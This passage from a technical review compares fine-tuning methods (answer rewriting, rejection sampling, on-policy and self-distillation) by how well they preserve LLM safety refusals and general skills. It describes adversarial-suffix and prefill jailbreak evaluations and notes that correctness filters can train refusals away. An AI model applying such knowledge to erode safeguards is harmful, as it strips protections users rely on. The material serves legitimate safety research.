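| Same | OpenFunctions | 99.81 / 88.85 | 98.27 / 87.31 | 99.23 / 94.42 | All (ends above start) |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, full fine-tuning | GSM8K | 99.81 / 88.85 | 84.62 / 37.31 | 88.46 / 63.46 | 51% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat, LoRA | GSM8K | 99.81 / 98.85 | 94.42 / 88.27 | 97.31 / 94.42 | 58% |
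| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LoRA | OpenFunctions | 95.58 / 94.81 | 88.85 / 79.81 | 92.12 / 96.15 | All (ends above start) |

Rewriting beat plain SFT on both safety measures in every row, but by very different amounts. After Dolly, plain SFT had cost the 7B model 324 of its 462 refusals under attack, and rewriting saved 240 of them. After GSM8K, it saved 56 of 177. (The paper's main table combines Dolly results from two slightly different rewriting instructions. The row above uses the instruction quoted earlier. With the other, the jailbreak safe rate was 69.62%.)

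Rewriting protected general helpfulness better than it protected refusals. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. Plain SFT on GSM8K cut the 7B model's win rate from 66.04% to 23.38%, while rewriting left it at 66.73%. But rewriting prevented only a third of the loss in jailbreak safety, so a study that measured only helpfulness would have missed the remaining safety loss.

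The results above the starting level probably reflect the attack's weakness more than the models' safety. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on rewritten answers refused more often with the suffixes (96.15%) than without them (92.12%), so the attack wasn't working. A fixed suffix may stop working when training changes the weights slightly, even if the model is no safer. For Llama-3, the raw safe rate is the better measure, and it shows that rewriting prevented about half of the drop that plain SFT caused.

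Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only AdvBench and fixed suffixes, and that most of their experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA. They also report a single figure for each setting, with no spread across repeated runs. That spread can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed. After four epochs, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Rewriting's 11-point gain on GSM8K is not much larger than that 9-point range, but its gains of 33 points on Alpaca and 46 on Dolly are much too large to be seed noise.

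### Reruns by other groups

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LookAhead Tuning*, repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat but changed almost every part of the safety test. They used the 330 harmful requests and the GPT-4 grading from Qi, Zeng and colleagues, and counted an answer as safe unless it received the worst score. They attacked the model with a prefill, which starts its reply with three tokens of a harmful answer and lets it continue.

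Under this attack, the safe rate fell from 90.30% to 46.97% after plain SFT on GSM8K, but only to 61.21% with rewriting. Rewriting therefore prevented 33% of the loss, almost exactly the share in the original paper, which makes it unlikely that keyword matching created the original result. Keyword matching was a reasonable concern because Heimann and Jacob report that string matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models by an amount that depends on the model's style. They used a language model as judge for that reason.

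Liu and colleagues also trained on the Samsum dialogue summaries. On plain harmful requests, the safe rate was 69.09% after ordinary SFT and 92.73% with rewriting, so rewriting prevented 78% of the safety loss. Under the prefill attack, the rates were 30.61% and 52.73%, and rewriting prevented 37% of the loss. Shallow safety alignment would explain the difference. If rewriting mostly protects the opening tokens of a refusal, it should help less when an attacker has already supplied the opening of the response.

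In the rerun, rewriting also reduced the gains from fine-tuning, which the original paper did not find. Plain SFT raised accuracy on GSM8K from 26.69% to 42.91%, while rewriting raised it only to 34.32%. On Samsum, rewriting kept about a fifth of the improvement in ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference summary. The changed wording may explain part of the Samsum result, but not the smaller gain in maths accuracy. Yang and colleagues had found the reverse on GSM8K, with 34.4% after rewriting and 31.9% after plain SFT. The two groups used different learning rates and numbers of epochs. In Liu and colleagues' runs, at least, some of the extra safety may come from the model having learned less.

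Their own method performed slightly better while keeping the reference answers almost intact. It tells the model in the prompt that the answer begins with "Let's solve this problem." and puts the same sentence at the start of the training answer. The first tokens are then easy to predict, so they produce little gradient. Under attack, the safe rate was 62.42% after fine-tuning on GSM8K and 56.67% after fine-tuning on Samsum, with task scores close to those of plain SFT. Because they were proposing a competing method, they had less reason to tune rewriting carefully. Still, if one fixed opening sentence gives about the same protection as rewriting the whole answer, much of the benefit of rewriting may also come from the opening.

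There is less evidence for newer models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released in 2024, is the newest model on which either group measured refusals after rewriting. The closest later test is Fraser and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, which answered the Dolly and Alpaca questions without seeing the reference answers and then trained on its own answers. Averaged over five seeds, it fulfilled far fewer harmful requests on SORRY-Bench than when it trained on the original answers. After one epoch on its own Dolly answers, it was slightly safer than before training, but with more epochs it became slightly less safe.

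This rules out the mechanics of fine-tuning, such as LoRA or compressing the weights to 4 bits, as the main cause of safety erosion in that setup. But this is a much easier test than rewriting, because with no reference answer and no filter, the training data contained little for the model to learn. The paper also calls the model instruction-tuned but links to the release without instruction training, so it is unclear how much safety training the starting model had.

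### Why maths benefits least

The fallback is an obvious possible cause of the poor result on GSM8K. Every failed rewrite puts an original answer back into the training set, and the check is strictest for maths. Yang and colleagues do not report how many rewrites failed. Suppose that rewriting every answer would prevent 93% of the safety loss, as on Alpaca, and that the benefit shrinks in proportion to the share of original answers. About two thirds of the GSM8K rewrites would then have to fail for the benefit to drop to 32%.

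That is implausible for grade-school problems when the model can see the solution. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied answer rewriting to harder maths, with a stricter check in which another model also judged the reasoning. Still, 53% of the rewrites by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 69% of those by Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 passed.

Other comparisons count against the fallback as the main cause. When Yang and colleagues trained the 7B model on GSM8K, presumably on the same mixture of rewritten and original answers each time, rewriting prevented 32% of the safety loss with LoRA and 51% with full fine-tuning. The two rewritten runs ended at nearly the same level, 65.58% and 63.46%, and the shares differ because plain SFT did more damage in the full run. Rewriting prevented only 37% of the loss on Samsum under the prefill attack, even though summaries have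 no final number to check. A few retained answers could still do disproportionate harm, because most of the damage occurs early in training. Retraining without the failed items would show how much they matter.

The amount of training differed too. Yang and colleagues made five passes over the whole GSM8K training set, about 7,500 problems, but two passes over 2,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. However, they trained slightly more on OpenHermes than on GSM8K, with two passes over 20,000 examples, and rewriting prevented 95% of the loss. The amount of training alone can't explain the result, although repeated passes over narrow data might still matter.

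I find the format of the answers a better candidate.

 

In the paper's GSM8K example, the reference solution works out how much more one person earned than another in three short lines of arithmetic. The rewritten solution adds "Here is the response:" in front but keeps the same three calculations in the same order. The Alpaca rewrite shares little with its one-sentence reference. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues, which found that harmless examples in list, bullet-point or mathematical formats tend to damage safety most. If a bare chain of calculations causes the damage, rewriting doesn't remove it. Lists seem less of a problem when the model writes them itself, since the Alpaca example became a list and rewriting worked well on that dataset.

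### Mixing rewritten and original answers

To test whether rewriting causes the improvement, Yang and colleagues varied the share of rewritten answers in the training data from none to all. As the share rose, safety, maths and helpfulness improved, and the weights moved less from their starting values. The tuned model's answers to AdvBench also became more similar to the starting model's, as measured by word overlap and similarity in meaning. In another experiment, training on more examples had the opposite effect on all of these measures.

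The steady improvement as the share of rewritten answers rises is good evidence that the rewriting itself matters. It is weaker support for the paper's explanation that forgetting comes from the gap between the model's distribution and the data's. The similarity scores and the safe rate come from the same AdvBench prompts. The starting model refuses nearly all of those prompts, so a tuned model that still refuses will produce similar text, and some of the correlation between similarity and safety is built into the measurement. The change in weights doesn't have this problem, but it leaves open whether the model has to write the answers itself or whether any smaller update would work as well.

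### Answers the model cannot or should not rewrite

Rewriting helps least with material the model doesn't understand. When a rewrite fails the check, training uses the original answer, so the method reverts to plain SFT on the examples the model has most to learn from. Wang and colleagues fell back on the original for 31% to 47% of the maths answers, depending on the model. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they also did so for 43% of logic answers and 38% of answers to medical exam questions.

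Where rewrites aren't checked, errors can enter the training set, and SFT would then teach the model its own mistakes. Yang and colleagues give an example from LIMA, a question about how slicing works in Python, the operation that selects part of a list. The reference answer correctly explains that a slice stops before its end position. The model's rewrite wrongly lists the items at positions 1, 3 and 5 as the result of `a[1:3:2]`, which returns only the item at position 1. It also describes `a[-2]` as returning the last two items, when it returns only the second from last.

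Even a correct rewrite may not be what the model would normally say. Wang and colleagues point out that the rewrite comes from $\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y, \text{instruction})$, while a user who asks the question gets an answer from $\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)$. For instance, the phrase "Here is the response:" probably comes from the rewriting instruction, and a model would rarely open a maths solution that way. They therefore used RL to train a separate rewriter, rewarding rewrites that passed the check, had a high probability given only the question, and differed from one another.

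| Model | Lost general skills saved: answer rewriting | Lost general skills saved: trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 25% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 33% | 62% |

Removing the reward for likely text lowered the 3B model's general score from 43.17 to 39.37, slightly below the 40.32 of ordinary answer rewriting. This supports the paper's diagnosis. But its benchmarks for forgetting cover knowledge and reasoning, so the gain may not carry over to refusals. Training the rewriter for the 3B model also takes about 38 GPU-hours, compared with about 6 for the fine-tuning itself.

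Yang and colleagues say in their conference slides that rewriting preserves the supervision in the original labels, which is a problem when those labels are harmful. If a dataset pairs a request for malware with working malware, a model that follows the rewriting instruction will produce the same malware in its own style. If the model refuses instead, its refusal would be a good training answer, but a check for agreement with the reference would reject it and restore the malware. Without that check, the refusal would stay in the training set, and rewriting would accidentally remove the harmful answer. Yang and colleagues trained only on ordinary task datasets, so their results don't show which outcome is most common.

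### Rewriting only some answers

Several later methods train on the model's own answer, unchanged, when it is good enough. In *Selective Self-Rehearsal* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024), the starting model answers each training question without seeing the reference answer, and another language model judges the result. If the model's answer is as good as the reference, it becomes the training target. Otherwise, the reference does. This avoids Wang and colleagues' objection, because the model produced the accepted answers from the question alone.

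The team trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to answer questions from a supplied document and to say so when the document doesn't contain the answer. Plain SFT reduced average scores on general benchmarks by up to 16.7%, compared with about 2% for selective self-rehearsal. The trained behaviour is a kind of refusal, but the model declines because it lacks information, not because a request is dangerous. The evaluation included no harmful requests, so it provides little evidence about safety erosion.

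It does add to the evidence against keyword matching. The team first detected when a model declined to answer by searching for phrases such as "I don't know". On 175 answers that two of the authors labelled by hand, keyword matching was right 86.6% of the time and a language-model judge 96%.

When the model's own answer is wrong, the method in *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) tries a paraphrase of the reference before falling back on the reference itself. More than half of the training answers were the model's own. *Mind the Gap* (2025) similarly has the model attempt each maths problem and rewrites the reference only where the attempt fails. In Wang and colleagues' rerun, the two Llama models retained general skills better with this method than with full rewriting, but Mistral retained them worse. Both papers report task performance,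 and the first also reports general skills, but neither paper's results directly show how its method affects refusals.

Selective methods could protect refusals better than full rewriting, since more of the training text is what the model would have written anyway. They could also do worse, because the remaining reference answers are mostly for questions the model got wrong, where the text is likely to differ most from what the model would write. Running the harmful-request tests on the models from these studies would be an easy way to find out.

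## Training on the model's own correct answers, once or in rounds

When none of the model's answers to a prompt is correct, rejection-sampling fine-tuning drops the prompt, whereas selective self-rehearsal uses the reference answer. The model therefore trains only on text it wrote from the question alone. If training on self-written text protects refusals, the effect should be clear with this method.

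### Sample, check, keep, train

An engineer needs a set of prompts and an automatic way to check the model's answers, such as comparing them with known final answers. A round of training then runs as follows.

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the model.
2. Check every answer and discard the wrong ones.
3. Run ordinary SFT on the rest.
4. Stop, or go back to step 1 with the updated model.

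The method is usually traced to STaR (2022) and RAFT (2023), which both repeat the cycle over several rounds. Many developers run it only once, as a first step when they have no human-written answers.

*Retaining by Doing*, for example, uses an MMLU training set of 12,000 questions and has the starting model write five answers to each, or 60,000 in all. It keeps every correct answer, so an easy question can supply five training examples and a hard one none. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model that gets about 41% of such questions right would yield roughly 24,000 examples.

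### Five ways to learn the same task

Chen and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each run taught a model one of three tasks: following instructions that a program can check (IFEval), answering multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target number (Countdown).

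The team measured forgetting as the fall in a model's average score on five tests: the two tasks it had not trained on, MATH (a set of harder maths problems), and the safety sets WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. The "drop" is this fall, and the "gain" is the rise in the model's score on the trained task.

They compared SFT on answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, SFT on the starting model's own answers, SFT on answers resampled at the start of each epoch, and two RL algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO. The same check removed wrong answers from all the SFT data. For the larger models, the table gives the gain and then the drop in percentage points. A negative drop means the other scores improved.

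| Model | Training task | SFT on the 70B model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
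| Qwen-2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Training Llama-3.1-8B on the 70B model's MMLU answers lowered its scores on the other tests by 38.5 points. Training it with GRPO instead improved its MMLU score more and raised the other scores by 0.2 points.

The REINFORCE column is the most relevant to rejection sampling, because the two methods are closely related when the reward is simply right or wrong, as in the 1–0 Reinforce runs by Shenfeld and colleagues. REINFORCE often learned less than GRPO, and a model that learns little would be expected to forget less. But on MMLU with the 8B Llama, it gained only 2.5 points less than SFT, and its drop was essentially zero, compared with 38.5 points for SFT.

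RL did cause some forgetting when Llama was trained on IFEval. This was also the only case in which removing GRPO's penalty for diverging from the starting model clearly worsened the trade-off. In the other cases, GRPO did about as well without the penalty, so the penalty is unlikely to explain the general result.

### Correct answers sampled once

Training the smaller models on their own answers, sampled only once, often caused as much forgetting as training them on the 70B model's text. The last column shows the share of the loss from SFT on outside answers that self-written answers prevent, the same measure used for the answer-rewriting results.

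| Model | Training task | Drop: 70B model's answers | Drop: own answers, sampled once | Drop: GRPO | Loss prevented by own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 | None (20% worse) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 | None (5% worse) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 52% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 | None (18% worse) |
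| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 | 34% |

So "severe forgetting" is fair for MMLU and Countdown, but not for IFEval. Chen and colleagues report the same overall pattern in the larger models: where one-off sampling nearly matched RL's gain on the new task, it caused a much larger drop on other tasks than RL did.

### Resampling at each epoch

The team then regenerated the training answers with the current model at the start of each epoch. This matched or beat SFT on the 70B model's answers at learning the new task, with little or no forgetting, though GRPO still forgot the least. The comparison covers both Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU. It leaves out Countdown and the Llama models, which had generally forgotten more than Qwen, so it does not test the method on the hardest cases.

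One-off and per-epoch sampling are the same during the first epoch, so any difference between them must come from later epochs, when one-off sampling reuses the old answers and per-epoch sampling generates new ones. A possible reason this matters is that training on fresh correct answers follows the gradient of the log pass rate on average, while training on old answers may not once the model has changed.

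Once the model always answers a question correctly, its pass rate cannot rise, so the average update from fresh answers is zero and training on that question stops by itself. Training on saved answers keeps pushing the model to memorise their particular wording. Sampling new answers each epoch has an effect between these two.

Another experiment in *Retaining by Doing* complicates this account. The team saved the answers that a model produced during a GRPO run and used them for ordinary SFT. The resulting model did only slightly worse than the GRPO model on the new task and forgot only slightly more. The saved answers were not fresh samples from the model under SFT, but they came from many successive versions of a closely related model, so they may have been more varied than answers from a single version. Variety may therefore matter as much as freshness. To separate the two, researchers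 could draw ten answers per question from the starting model and train once on each, instead of drawing five and training twice, but the paper doesn't include that test.

### What the average implies about safety

Chen and colleagues chose the two safety sets because fine-tuning often erodes safety, but the paper gives no separate score for either.

For one run, the reported averages give a rough upper limit on the safety scores. *Tune for Retention* used the same evaluation code and found that, before training, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 43.4% on the five tests that measure forgetting after MMLU training. Training once on the model's own MMLU answers lowered the average by 34.6 points, which would leave about 8.8%, or 44 points in total across the five tests. Even if the other three scores fell to zero, the two safety scores could not have averaged more than about 22%.

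The starting safety scores were almost certainly much higher. Instruction-following accounted for 29 of the 217 points, leaving 188 for MATH, Countdown and the two safety sets. If the model scored 30% on each of the maths tests, its safety scores averaged 64%. A 1-billion-parameter model would have needed to average at least 72% on MATH and Countdown for safety not to have fallen. This assumes that the two teams measured similar starting scores, which is reasonable given the shared code but not certain.

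A model can score low on safety without giving an attacker useful help. Chen and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval, which tests general helpfulness, on models trained on the 70B model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from 41.6% to 11.6% after training on MMLU and to 0.0% after training on Countdown. The released Countdown answers contain no reasoning, so a model may have learned to reply to everything with an equation. An equation in reply to a request for malware isn't a refusal, but it doesn't help the attacker either.

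The average is even less informative when it barely changes. A gain in maths can offset a loss of refusals, and some models have little measured safety to lose. In its own evaluation, which may use a different prompt format, *Tune for Retention* reports a starting score of 21.5% on WildJailbreak for Qwen2.5-7B. If that score fell to zero, a five-test average would fall by only 4.3 points. The "mild to no" forgetting with per-epoch sampling is therefore good evidence about overall retention, but it does not rule out a serious loss of resistance to jailbreaks.

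### Why answer rewriting looked more successful

Yang and colleagues also generated their training answers only once, yet rewriting reduced the loss of refusals on all seven datasets. In theory, rewriting should do worse than rejection sampling, because the model sees the reference answer as it writes. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the results show the opposite.

Yang and colleagues mostly used LoRA, while Chen and colleagues appear to have updated all the weights, which can do more damage. But when Yang and colleagues tried full fine-tuning on GSM8K, rewriting still prevented 51% of the loss in jailbreak safety, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

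**Learning rate.** The appendix to *Retaining by Doing* gives a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for the two smaller models, which is high for full fine-tuning. At $10^{-5}$, SFT on self-generated answers sampled once caused less forgetting, but the model did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs instead of two. The amount of forgetting therefore depends partly on the choice to train hard enough for gains similar to RL's. The rate used for the 8B model is uncertain, because the appendix gives $5\times10^{-6}$ but, according to *Tune for Retention*, the released training script uses $5\times10^{-5}$. *Tune for Retention* reran the SFT on outside answers with gentler settings and found far less forgetting, but it did not rerun SFT on self-generated answers, whether sampled once or in rounds.

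The learning rate can't explain the differences between tasks. Llama-3.2-1B was trained on its own answers with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for IFEval and MMLU, but it lost 6.9 points with IFEval and 34.6 with MMLU.

The two papers use different baselines. Chen and colleagues compare one-off sampling with RL, which forgets almost nothing, while Yang and colleagues compare rewriting with plain SFT, which forgets a lot. The 74% in the IFEval row for Llama would have looked like a success in the rewriting paper, where the figure for Dolly was also 74%. The outside answers differ too. Yang and colleagues replaced text from a range of sources, some of it very terse, whereas Chen and colleagues compared a model's own answers with filtered ones from another chat model. For the Llama models, that chat model came from the same family. The self-written text therefore differed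 less from the outside answers, which helps explain why its benefit was small, but not why it did more harm on MMLU.

Keyword matching on AdvBench counts refusals directly, while skills make up three fifths of Chen and colleagues' average, so a method could preserve refusals and still do badly on that average. This probably doesn't explain the MMLU result for Llama-3.2-1B because, judging by the arithmetic, its safety scores almost certainly collapsed too.

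**Variety of the training data** seems to best explain the pattern across tasks. IFEval has varied prompts, and one-off sampling prevented at least half of the loss there in both small models. MMLU and Countdown repeat one question format thousands of times, and the MMLU prompt also dictates the closing sentence, "The answer is:" followed by an option. Similarly, rewriting prevented 93% of the loss on Alpaca's general instructions but 32% on GSM8K's maths problems. A model trained on the same format in every example can learn to use it everywhere, regardless of who wrote the answers. OpenFunctions doesn't fit this explanation, because its format is narrow and rewriting still worked well, but plain SFT had done very little damage on that dataset.

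The amount of data may add to the effect. Two epochs on 24,000 correct MMLU answers come to about 48,000 examples, while Yang and colleagues used 4,000 each for Alpaca and Dolly. However, they used 40,000 for OpenHermes and saw no comparable collapse.

No published experiment varies these factors one at a time. A useful test would run rewriting and one-off sampling on the same prompts, with the same model and learning rate, and count refusals after each.

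### What a correctness filter misses

The filter in these experiments checks whether an answer solves the task. All the target tasks are harmless, so the training set contains no harmful requests or refusals of them. Any protection for refusals has to come indirectly, from the small size of the update.

Filtering for correct answers can even train a model to refuse less. Suppose a cautious model writes five answers to a multiple-choice question about how a virus enters cells. Three are correct, one is wrong and one is a refusal. The filter discards the wrong answer and the refusal, and training on the other three makes a refusal less likely next time. That is an improvement here, because the model should have answered this question. But the same weights are used for dangerous questions about viruses, and nothing in the method stops the model from becoming more willing to answer those too.

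RL with a correctness reward has the same bias, because a refusal earns zero. Its average drops were near zero, which suggests that the bias did limited harm on these tasks, though this is hard to confirm without separate safety scores. Domains that border on dangerous material, such as biology or computer security, would be a harder test.

An engineer could add a safety classifier to the filter to remove harmful text from the training answers, but the classifier would not add refusals. The data will include refusals only if the prompts include harmful requests and the check accepts a refusal as the right answer.

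### The price of fresh answers

Sampling takes computing time that ordinary SFT doesn't need. With five answers to each of 12,000 questions, two rounds require 120,000 answers, the same number GRPO generates over two epochs when it also samples five per question. Per-epoch sampling is more efficient mainly because engineers can generate a whole round in one large job before training, instead of alternating between sampling and training at every step. Chen and colleagues expect a substantial efficiency gain but publish no timings. *Tune for Retention* estimates that training with demonstration-conditioned self-distillation, which samples at every step, takes about 1.9 times as much computing as SFT.

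The lower the pass rate, the more answers the model must generate for each one it keeps. At a pass rate of 40%, it generates an average of 2.5 answers for each one kept, and five samples include at least one correct answer 92% of the time. At 1%, it generates 100 for each one kept, and five samples include a correct answer only 5% of the time. Some of the few answers kept for hard questions may also be lucky guesses, since a multiple-choice check verifies only the final letter and not the reasoning.

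RL has the same problem. Karan, Chen and Du (2026) point out in *Finetuning with Sampling* that if every sampled answer to a question fails, the rewards don't vary and the model gets no learning signal from that question. They recommend rejection sampling when a model can reliably solve the task, and propose a different method when it can't.

Their method starts from an expert's correct answer and edits it step by step towards the model's own style. At each step, the algorithm proposes a new version $y'$ of the current answer $y$. It rejects any version that is no longer correct. Otherwise, if proposals in both directions are equally likely, it accepts the change with probability

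$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_0(y'\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)$$

In the earlier three-answer example, the expert supplies answer C, which has a probability of 0.01 under the starting model. The algorithm always accepts a proposal to move from C to A, which has a probability of 0.30, and accepts a proposal to move back one time in thirty. After many steps, it produces A and C in the ratio 30 to 1, the same ratio as rejection sampling, but it does not need the model to generate a correct answer unaided. Karan and colleagues prove that extra steps of the exact algorithm never increase the KL divergence from the starting model. The exact algorithm can need exponentially many steps for long texts, so in practice they use an approximation that works through the answer block by block.

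On a chemistry task, SFT on the edited answers beat SFT on the originals and demonstration-conditioned self-distillation in accuracy and retention. The edits took place once, before training, so a fixed dataset can cause little forgetting if it is close enough to the model. This counts against the idea that only regular resampling works. But Karan and colleagues measured retention in that comparison with MMLU and AMC competition maths problems, and neither tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

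## Distilling from a teacher on the model's own samples

A model can learn from questions it always gets wrong through on-policy distillation, but not through rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher gives its own next-token probabilities at each position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. When the answer is wrong, the teacher's probabilities carry information about where it went wrong.

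### Learning from every token

With $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Each gradient step treats the sampled answer $y$ as fixed, which keeps training stable.

The simpler alternative is to have the teacher write answers and run ordinary SFT on them. Every prefix $y_{<t}$ then comes from the teacher, and the target at each position is the single token the teacher wrote. The student is never trained to continue its own text, which it must do once deployed. An early error can leave it with a prefix unlike those it was trained on, which makes further errors more likely.

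The size of the updates also differs. Under the loss above, a step changes the score of each possible token $v$ in proportion to $\pi_T(v) - \pi_\theta(v)$. Ordinary SFT is the special case in which the teacher gives the training token a probability of 1. If the teacher and student assign the same probabilities, distillation produces no update, whereas the updates from SFT on a model's own unfiltered samples cancel only on average.

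Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues introduced the method for language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. They borrowed the idea from imitation learning, in which an expert labels the situations that a learner's own actions lead to. Earlier methods for language models had mixed student text with a fixed dataset. They wanted to compress models, so they used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters to train students with 77 to 800 million. On average, the students improved 2.1 times as much on summarisation as with older distillation methods, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

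Distilling on the student's own samples can still cause substantial forgetting if the teacher behaves very differently from the student, because training then changes the student greatly. The teacher can be a larger model, an earlier checkpoint of the student (one way to restore lost refusals), or the student itself with extra information in its prompt.

### The same model, shown the answer

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* uses demonstration-conditioned self-distillation. The teacher's prompt adds an expert's worked answer and an instruction to "answer with a response of your own, including the thinking process".

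One of the paper's tasks is choosing the right call to a software tool. Suppose a user wants a reminder about a dentist appointment, and the tool offers the functions `create_event` and `create_reminder`. The expert's answer uses `create_reminder`. For simplicity, assume each function name is one token. A training step then runs as follows.

1. The student sees the request and the tool's description, but not the expert's answer. It writes some reasoning and reaches the function name, where it gives `create_event` a probability of 0.60 and `create_reminder` 0.30. It samples `create_event`, which is wrong.
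2. The teacher receives the same request with the expert's answer. It writes nothing, but computes probabilities along the student's text. At the function name, it gives `create_event` 0.05 and `create_reminder` 0.90.
3. The update lowers the score of `create_event` by 0.55 units and raises that of `create_reminder` by 0.60. In the reasoning before it, where the two models mostly agree, little changes.
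4. The teacher's weights $\phi$ move slightly toward the student's: $\phi \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\phi$.

SFT on the expert's answer would also raise the score of `create_reminder`, but it would push the student toward the expert's wording at every other position.

The paper tests values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.05. At 0.01, the original weights still make up half of the teacher after 69 steps. The paper derives the method from reverse KL but in practice uses forward KL, which performed better.

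The method assumes that a model shown a good answer behaves like the best policy close to its current one. In a check on the tool task with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model solved 42% of the examples unaided and all of them when it saw the demonstrations. The KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68 nats for the demonstration-conditioned teacher, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the same demonstrations. Under this assumption, the method is equivalent to RL with the reward

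$$r(y) = \log\pi(y\mid x,c) - \log\pi(y\mid x)$$

where $c$ is the demonstration. An answer earns a positive reward if seeing the demonstration makes the model more likely to give it. No one has to write a reward function, which is the method's main practical attraction.

### New skills, new facts and old benchmarks

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on chemistry questions, tool use and clinical reasoning. They measured retention as the average score on six older benchmarks, which was 65.5 before training.

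| Task learned | Task score: start | Task score: SFT | Task score: self-distillation | Older benchmarks: SFT | Older benchmarks: self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Clinical reasoning | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation learned more than SFT on every task and prevented at least 92% of the loss on the older benchmarks. The team chose the settings for every method by the best score on the new task, so SFT was not tuned for retention. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* compared the two methods at a range of learning rates. Higher rates increased forgetting in both, but more gradually with self-distillation.

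The six benchmarks cover coding (HumanEval), instruction-following (IFEval), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande). None of them tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the low forgetting is not evidence about safety.

After chemistry training with self-distillation, the average score fell by only 1.0 point, but instruction-following fell from 74.3 to 66.8. Gains in coding and on WinoGrande offset much of that drop. Instruction-following, like refusal, comes largely from post-training, and Padmanabhan and colleagues found the gains from that stage to be the most fragile. A model could therefore lose a similar share of its refusals while its average score on this suite barely changed.

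In another experiment, the model learned about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly after self-distillation and 80% after SFT. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, the scores were 98% and 80%. The teacher saw both the source article and a worked answer. When the teacher saw only the article, the student's score dropped from 89% to 75%.

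The team then trained one model on the three skills in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept earlier skills as it learned new ones, while with SFT each skill declined soon after training moved on. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proposes a theoretical explanation. In its model of reasoning, SFT drives the probability of old correct paths toward zero if they conflict with the new task, while self-distillation preserves them. The theory also predicts that SFT keeps old knowledge that doesn't conflict, so it explains safety erosion poorly. Refusing a request for malware doesn't obviously conflict with solving a chemistry problem, yet SFT on harmless data weakens refusals.

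### What the method depends on

Self-distillation fails if the model can't make good use of the demonstration. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters, but about 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. It also works poorly for large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it doesn't already do so.

The demonstration explains only part of the gains. On the tool task, Shenfeld and colleagues had the same teacher write answers in advance and trained the student on them, which is close to answer rewriting. They also tried training the student to match the teacher's full probabilities on those answers. Both methods beat SFT on the expert's answers but fell short of distillation on fresh student samples. The comparison covers accuracy on the new task, so it doesn't show which version would protect refusals better.

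Fresh samples cost time. The paper puts training at about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the elapsed time.

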